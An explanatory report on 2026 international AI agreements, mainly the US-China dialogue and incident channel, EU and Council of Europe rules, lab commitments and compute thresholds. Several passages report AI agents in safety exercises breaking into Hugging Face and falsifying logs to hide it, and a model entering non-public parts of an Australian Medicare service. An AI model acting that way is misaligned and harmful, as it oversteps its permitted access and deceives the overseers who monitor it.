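# Agreements between governments on frontier AI and their authority over the companies that build it

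## Who decides what a frontier lab builds

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. A frontier lab is a company that trains such models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. The labs decide how large a model to train, how to test it and when to release it, within any limits governments set. Governments worry about risks such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI systems. They have begun to make agreements with each other about frontier models.

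Governments make these agreements, but companies train the models. A promise from the American government to the Chinese government places no duty on OpenAI until some American authority turns it into one through law, licence, contract or pressure. The state can compel a company with a law or licence, or use its weight as a customer through a contract. OpenAI, for instance, has a contract to supply AI services on the US Defense Department's classified systems, as the Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Pressure is fast because it requires no legal basis, but a second government has little reason to rely on it, since the first can drop it without changing any law.

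### Where the labs and the chips are

A government can have authority over a lab as its home state, where the lab is incorporated or does its main work, or as a host state, where its models are sold or the data centres it uses stand. As of late 2026, the United States is home to most of the leading labs. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and counts DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers of frontier models. The newest releases listed in *AI #195*, by the commentator Zvi in November 2026, came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the makers of China's Qwen models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which also gives the British government some claim. The chip supply chain extends to other countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on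 lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, according to *What makes compute usage regulation promising for AI governance?*, an undated explainer. Google also designs its own chips, so Nvidia does not have a complete monopoly. Washington and Beijing together have home-state authority over nearly every frontier lab, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments, which have no leading lab of their own, can still affect what all of them can build.

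### From buying chips to selling abroad

A lab starts by buying chips or renting them from a cloud company. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a 2024 research report, gives the standard reasons for governments to intervene at this point. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can acquire or run without being noticed. Because chips are physical goods, governments can also withhold them and count them. Governments usually use export controls, which require their permission before goods, software or technology go to certain places, persons or uses. These controls work only across a border, so the United States can use them to keep Nvidia's chips from DeepSeek but not from OpenAI. Enforcement is also imperfect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's co-founder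 Jensen Huang in December 2026 about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed, and that he denied knowledge of it.

The lab then trains the model, and no American federal agency has to approve the training run. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary testing of frontier models and includes a clause that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release them. The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), because the law presumes "systemic risk" above that figure, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *European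 Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The provider does not have to ask for permission when it notifies the office, and these duties cover only models that a company places, or means to place, on the European market.

Labs still largely decide for themselves whether to stop a training run. In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models, as Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would change this. Hashim and colleagues write that it would allow a body in the Commerce Department to require labs to stay within limits on the growth of a model's capabilities or on the inputs to its development.

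The American government has built most of its oversight of frontier labs around testing, and nearly all of it depends on the labs' consent. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Labs may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that a major developer may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these gaps are, because the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish the text, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models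 remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for any agreement between states, because a partner that wants to test an American model for itself may find that the lab is not free to share it.

Labs usually use a new model internally before they sell it, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. Governments have the least control at this step because rules about release and sale do not yet apply. The current arrangement is an accord between the Trump administration and six companies: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31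 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. The SAFE draft would go much further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use, although Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

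In 2026 the US government exerted its power over AI companies at the point of public release. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad launch waited until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI itself said publicly that it had held back at the government's request, so the evidence of pressure does not come only from a critic. A second bill, the MONITOR Act, would turn the practice into law by requiring approval before release.

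When a lab sells abroad, two governments can regulate the sale. The home state can restrict the export, although American export law fits AI models badly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that a Biden-era rule would have put model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on the control list, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The host state can set conditions for entry to its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from any provider that wants European customers, including an American lab. It can also evaluate the provider's model, require safety measures or a recall, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models set out these powers (European Commission, 2025).

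### How to measure a training run

Many rules and proposals refer to training compute because officials can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The basic calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for the network. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

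10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Over that range, the same chips running for 90 days yield from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run in the example passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days, but it uses far less compute than the largest runs. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, based on extrapolation.

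A second method estimates compute from the model rather than the data centre. For an ordinary dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which works out the corrections. A model with 260 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the run above. An inspector with access to both sets of records could compare the two results.

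Deciding which operations to include is harder. The European Commission counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the lab later threw away. It leaves out safety evaluations and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model from which a new model learns by distillation, so a small model can gain ability from a large one and still have a low count. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If two states agreed on a number but not on these definitions, they could disagree in good faith about whether a lab had exceeded it.

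### What states can agree

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It may consist of several documents, and it is a treaty whether governments call it a convention, a protocol or an exchange of notes. Oral agreements between governments and agreements between a state and an international organisation can also be binding, but they fall outside this definition.

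A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. A government that breaks one may lose credibility and invite retaliation, but its partner cannot claim a breach of international law. In a dialogue, governments commit to even less. They agree to meet or exchange information, which they can do without changing anything for any lab. The 2026 understandings between the United States and China include a dialogue.

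An arrangement's effect on companies depends on domestic law as well as on whether the arrangement is legally binding. A treaty can leave a lab unaffected for years if the state has not passed an implementing law, meaning a domestic statute or regulation that turns the international promise into duties for people and companies. If a government already has the power to issue orders, even a political commitment it makes can change a lab's plans within days.

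### An invented case

Suppose two states, A and B, promise each other that nobody under their authority will train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. (The figure is for easy arithmetic; labs have already passed it.) The wording matters because if the governments promised only not to train such a model themselves, they could keep their word while every private lab trained one.

State A now needs domestic legal power. If its parliament has passed an implementing law, a regulator can act; if not, officials can only ask the lab to cooperate. A US president who tried to act without that power would probably fail. According to an analysis of the June executive order for Just Security, a mandatory permit scheme needs either an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly block a scheme with neither.

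Once the regulator has this power, it issues an order to the lab. The lab must report any training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and it must stop the run before it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. The lab has no duty that a court can enforce until the regulator issues this order.

Someone also has to check that the lab stays within the limit. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the lab would need about 289 days to reach it, and an inspector who came every six months would find the run in progress. With 100,000 chips it would need 29 days, and the whole run could fall between two visits. State B must also find out whether A's inspectors are doing their work honestly, since A may be reluctant to catch its own most valuable company.

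If the lab exceeds the limit, State A can fine the company or shut down its data centre. State B ordinarily has no such power over a company in A. It can complain to A's government, suspend its own promise, or withhold chips if it supplies them, but it can act directly against the lab only where it is a host state. The lab may have moved the run to a data centre in a third state, C, which made no promise. A's law could cover what its companies do abroad, but A's inspectors would still need C's permission to enter the data centre.

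## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They have not made a promise like the one between states A and B. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The clearest written record of what they agreed about AI is two short clauses that the governments published separately in September.

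### From Geneva to New York

President Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history from Fudan University in Shanghai. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set up no joint project, as Geopolitechs noted in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Biden and Xi did settle one point of substance in November 2024, when Xi publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the research institute MIRI, counts this among the encouraging signs from Beijing. Governments decide who or what controls their nuclear weapons, so neither needed anything from an AI lab to keep this promise.

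Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue about AI between the two governments but gave no agenda, the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off, which the newsletter aisafetychina took as a sign that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety issues. Bessent's aim could affect labs that publish their model weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese labs do, but it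 would not affect how capable a model either country builds.

An incident in July showed why two governments might want to warn each other. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June. It reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If American AI agents broke into a Chinese government system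 in the same way, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the US government had sent them.

The governments planned to hold their first AI talks of Trump's current presidency in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

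### The two September texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the 25th the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day the Chinese government issued its own list of eight results, which Xinhua carried in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on that list. The American wording below comes from quotations in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

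| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
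| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The clauses match so closely that officials probably worked from a common draft. The difference over dates is trivial. The difference over names has more to do with Trump's taste than with scope. He told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government's text uses "AI" throughout instead of his term. If an alert came, though, officials might have to decide whether a failure in an ordinary AI product was an "SI incident", and the two names would give them grounds to disagree.

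The two governments promised to meet for the dialogue and made a political commitment to build the channel, but neither text is a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but this is separate from the AI channel.

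### What would count as an incident

Both governments promised a channel for incidents but did not define "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The American proposal in New York had covered incidents that could affect national security, but neither published clause includes this qualification. The negotiators may have dropped it or left it for later.

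Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. If an American agent entered a Chinese statistics service as OpenAI's model entered the Australian one, and did no damage, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

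Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, included both research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI. American agencies have since set a different scope in voluntary guidance for companies. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition, but an attack in which criminals instruct an agent does not, however much damage it causes. The United States and China have not publicly applied the definition to the channel.

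The United States and China also have to agree on how to respond to an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that the two countries still have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert would help only if the government receiving it believed it. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which suggests the channel would need more than one level of urgency.

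### The November exchange

Bessent described the planned talks most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents, and said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. His mention of testing before release was the closest any American official came to putting the labs' own work on the agenda. But he was describing what he expected officials to discuss, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

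It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. As of 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it or said who would staff the incident channel. Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue or a document from one. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, so either government could say that conversation was the exchange. If it was, the public record does not show that the governments shared a list of incidents, compared testing methods or agreed on a threshold.

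### What came out of Shenzhen

The presidents met on 19 November. The Chinese government's account of the meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but gives no details, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi also called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This was Xi's own appeal, not a joint undertaking. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* after the summit.

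Trump and Xi also issued a written declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, as Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

The most specific claim about AI came from Bessent after the talks. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the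 first version of the agreement but might not break the second. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which version the presidents accepted, or whether Xi would describe it the same way.

Even the narrower version covers more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak word, because an officer who approves a machine's proposal in two seconds is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

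Trump himself made the vaguest claim, saying at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries. Days earlier, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Guardrails that only the United States and China agreed on might be compatible with this position, since neither country would answer to an international body. Labs have nothing to comply with until the governments publish what the guardrails contain.

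### What the agreements require of a lab

The September texts do not restrict what a lab may train or release. The governments set no limit on compute or capabilities and agreed on no test that a model must pass, so OpenAI or DeepSeek could start a training run of any size and publish the resulting model without breaking either government's promise. The military agreement that Bessent described would bind armed forces. It could affect a lab only if the Pentagon or the Chinese military wrote the agreement's requirement into a defence contract.

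The incident channel would place some demands on companies, because Washington can warn Beijing about an American agent only if it knows what the agent did. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and the United States has no such federal law. A reporting law would only require the lab to disclose what had gone wrong, and the lab could otherwise operate as before.

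### Why neither government offered to slow down

The United States has openly refused to slow AI development. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to share the technology, CBS News reported. He had already argued that slowing down would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also objected on principle, and Stan quoted him as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

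These are separate arguments, and an agreement between the two countries would address only part of Trump's. If both governments stopped their labs at the same level, American companies would not be slowing down alone. But China could keep developing its models until they reached that level, and the United States would lose the lead Trump wants to keep. A country that believes it is ahead therefore has a reason to reject even a limit that binds its rival equally. Kratsios's objection would apply to an international regulator whichever country was ahead, but it is weaker against an agreement in which each government polices its own companies.

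Beijing has given no comparable refusal in its statements about these meetings, but it has not offered to slow down either. Guo said in May that the two countries should promote AI development and improve its governance. Before the September summit, Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in an analysis that China had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. Outsiders therefore have to infer China's reasons for pressing ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States has an advantage but China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. On that reading, China would give up its chance of catching up if it agreed to stop while behind. New American chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, gave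 China another reason to distrust an American offer.

### A first step or a ceiling

McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still saw some use in the dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks and gain confidence in the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also had modest hopes, and called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

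They disagree mainly about whether more will follow, and the events of November give more support to McGuire. The easiest next steps would have been to define what counts as an incident, name the officials who would answer a call and hold the promised exchange on an announced date. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced none of these steps, and the published accounts of the summit do not mention them. If the presidents accepted the military agreement as Bessent described, it is the best evidence for the other side, because it goes beyond anything in the September texts. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

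Trump's reluctance to share American technology also limits what the talks can achieve, because officials cannot compare ways of testing models without revealing something about the models. Chan suggested that the governments could begin by sharing non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported. For example, they could share the time of an incident, the systems affected and the steps taken to stop it without revealing how a lab trained its model.

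## What other international arrangements ask of labs

The United States, China and many other governments have also joined wider arrangements on AI. Only one is a treaty, and it is not yet in force. The rest are political commitments, technical cooperation between government testers, or forums for discussion. Labs themselves made the most specific promises about frontier models, at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

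### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify the convention, formally accepting it as binding, promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2024). This would cover a lab's work running a chatbot for a tax office. For companies' other AI activities, a party has a looser duty to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The European Commission (2025), proposing that the EU join, explained that each party may meet this duty by applying the convention's obligations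 to companies or by taking other appropriate measures.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention can either apply its obligations to private actors or take other appropriate measures. Their declarations, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, show different choices. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. The EU will too, mainly through its AI Act. That act already binds companies that sell in Europe, so the EU's ratification of the convention changed little for an American lab. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without naming them. A lab's home state could follow Ukraine and then offer a voluntary testing programme as its measure. Other parties might object that this was too weak, but the article that gives parties the choice does not list which measures would be enough.

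The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier lab does. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes, so it would not normally cover a training run. It does cover testing that could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a party might invoke this exception after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a safety exercise. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. This exemption would probably include OpenAI's work on classified American defence systems.

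Some of this weakness dates from the negotiations. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the drafters had lowered the level of protection. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly wanted a stronger text. It called on member states to recognise on ratification that the convention applies fully to private actors, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

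As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members.

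The law of treaties still requires signatories that have not ratified to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose, but this falls far short of a duty to regulate labs. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gained a reputation for supporting the convention when they signed it, while ratifying it may take up parliamentary time and require new domestic rules. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The conference will not be a court and will have no power to punish states or labs.

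### Summit declarations

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration there. They agreed that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they encouraged those developers to be open about how they measure and reduce risk. The declaration is a political commitment between governments and does not commit the labs themselves to anything.

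Later summits covered a broader agenda and focused somewhat less on frontier risk. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The most recent summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on access to AI and its economic benefits. Neither summit imposed a legal duty on labs or created a body to check what they do.

### The promises labs made in Seoul

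At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek did not. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

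This last promise comes close to a limit on development, but each lab sets its own limit. A lab might decide that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It also chooses the test for "substantial help", runs the test and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two labs could train equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its promise.

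The promise to publish is the easiest to check, and the signatories have a mixed record. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frontier safety policies in 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its framework that August.

There is less evidence on whether labs follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments and had first released the model as an experimental version. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release, and the commitments did not appoint anyone to decide. Outsiders have even less chance of catching a lab that trains a model past its own threshold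 and keeps it in-house. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 are consistent with the Seoul promise, but both labs also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaires

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 asks companies to test models before and after release, report incidents, protect model weights from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary and sets no threshold above which a lab must stop developing a model.

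Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected reports on how companies apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company answers the same set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers, so a customer or regulator can compare them and notice what a company left out. But the OECD does not inspect companies to verify their answers, and a company that sends no report faces no penalty.

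### What government testers can do without permission

Several governments have set up their own institutes to test AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and more exactly describes the members' joint work of developing measurement methods. China is not a member.

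The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models and compare results. They began with Meta's Llama 3.1, then tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, and in 2025 moved on to agents. They found that seemingly small choices, such as test settings or how testers grade an answer, could change the outcome. If two governments agreed to ban models that failed a safety test, one could pass a model that the other failed, even if both tested it honestly. The exercises help reduce that risk, but they were meant to improve the tests rather than to decide whether a lab could release a model.

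The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. They do need it to test an unreleased model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading labs had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had appeared to promise at Bletchley. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The labs still decided which version the testers saw and for how long.

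If a lab refuses, an institute usually has no power to compel it. The institute can wait for the release and then test the model as an ordinary customer would, or download the weights if the lab publishes them. The American institute tested DeepSeek's published models this way in September 2025. Such tests give a government information about a model already in use, but they come too late to prevent its release and don't cover models the lab keeps to itself. The EU is an exception within the network, because the AI Act gives the Commission its own powers to evaluate models. Elsewhere, an institute depends on its government to put pressure on the lab, as the American government did in 2026.

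Countries outside the network are also building ties with its members. On 12 November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK's institute and AI Norway, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two bodies would share testing practices and knowledge about the risks of advanced models. The statement would not automatically give Norway any confidential access that a lab had granted the British institute.

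### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The panel summarises research for governments in an annual report, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The Dialogue brings governments and other participants together to discuss AI, and the General Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can demand information from a lab, and their mandates cover only non-military AI.

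The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The briefing placed no duty on their companies or anyone else. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could order states to regulate their labs, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Chinese government offered the city as its headquarters. Li spoke of coordinating countries' rules and helping developing countries gain access to AI, but he did not propose a limit on frontier models or a right to inspect labs. The organisation could influence labs if its members adopted common rules, but unless the United States joined, it would have no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through their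 home government. The Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI makes American membership unlikely.

### Supply-chain pacts

The United States has put more effort into agreements about the chips, minerals, energy and networks that AI depends on. The main one is Pax Silica, which began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025).

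The declaration names "frontier foundation models" as one of the technologies on which members should work together. Members will try to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own rules. If South Korea has no law against selling a certain component to China, the declaration does not create one.

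Pax Silica has grown quickly. The EU joined in June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan. The group includes the governments of Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Together the members could keep a lab from getting chips if they agreed on whom to exclude and changed their laws to match. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

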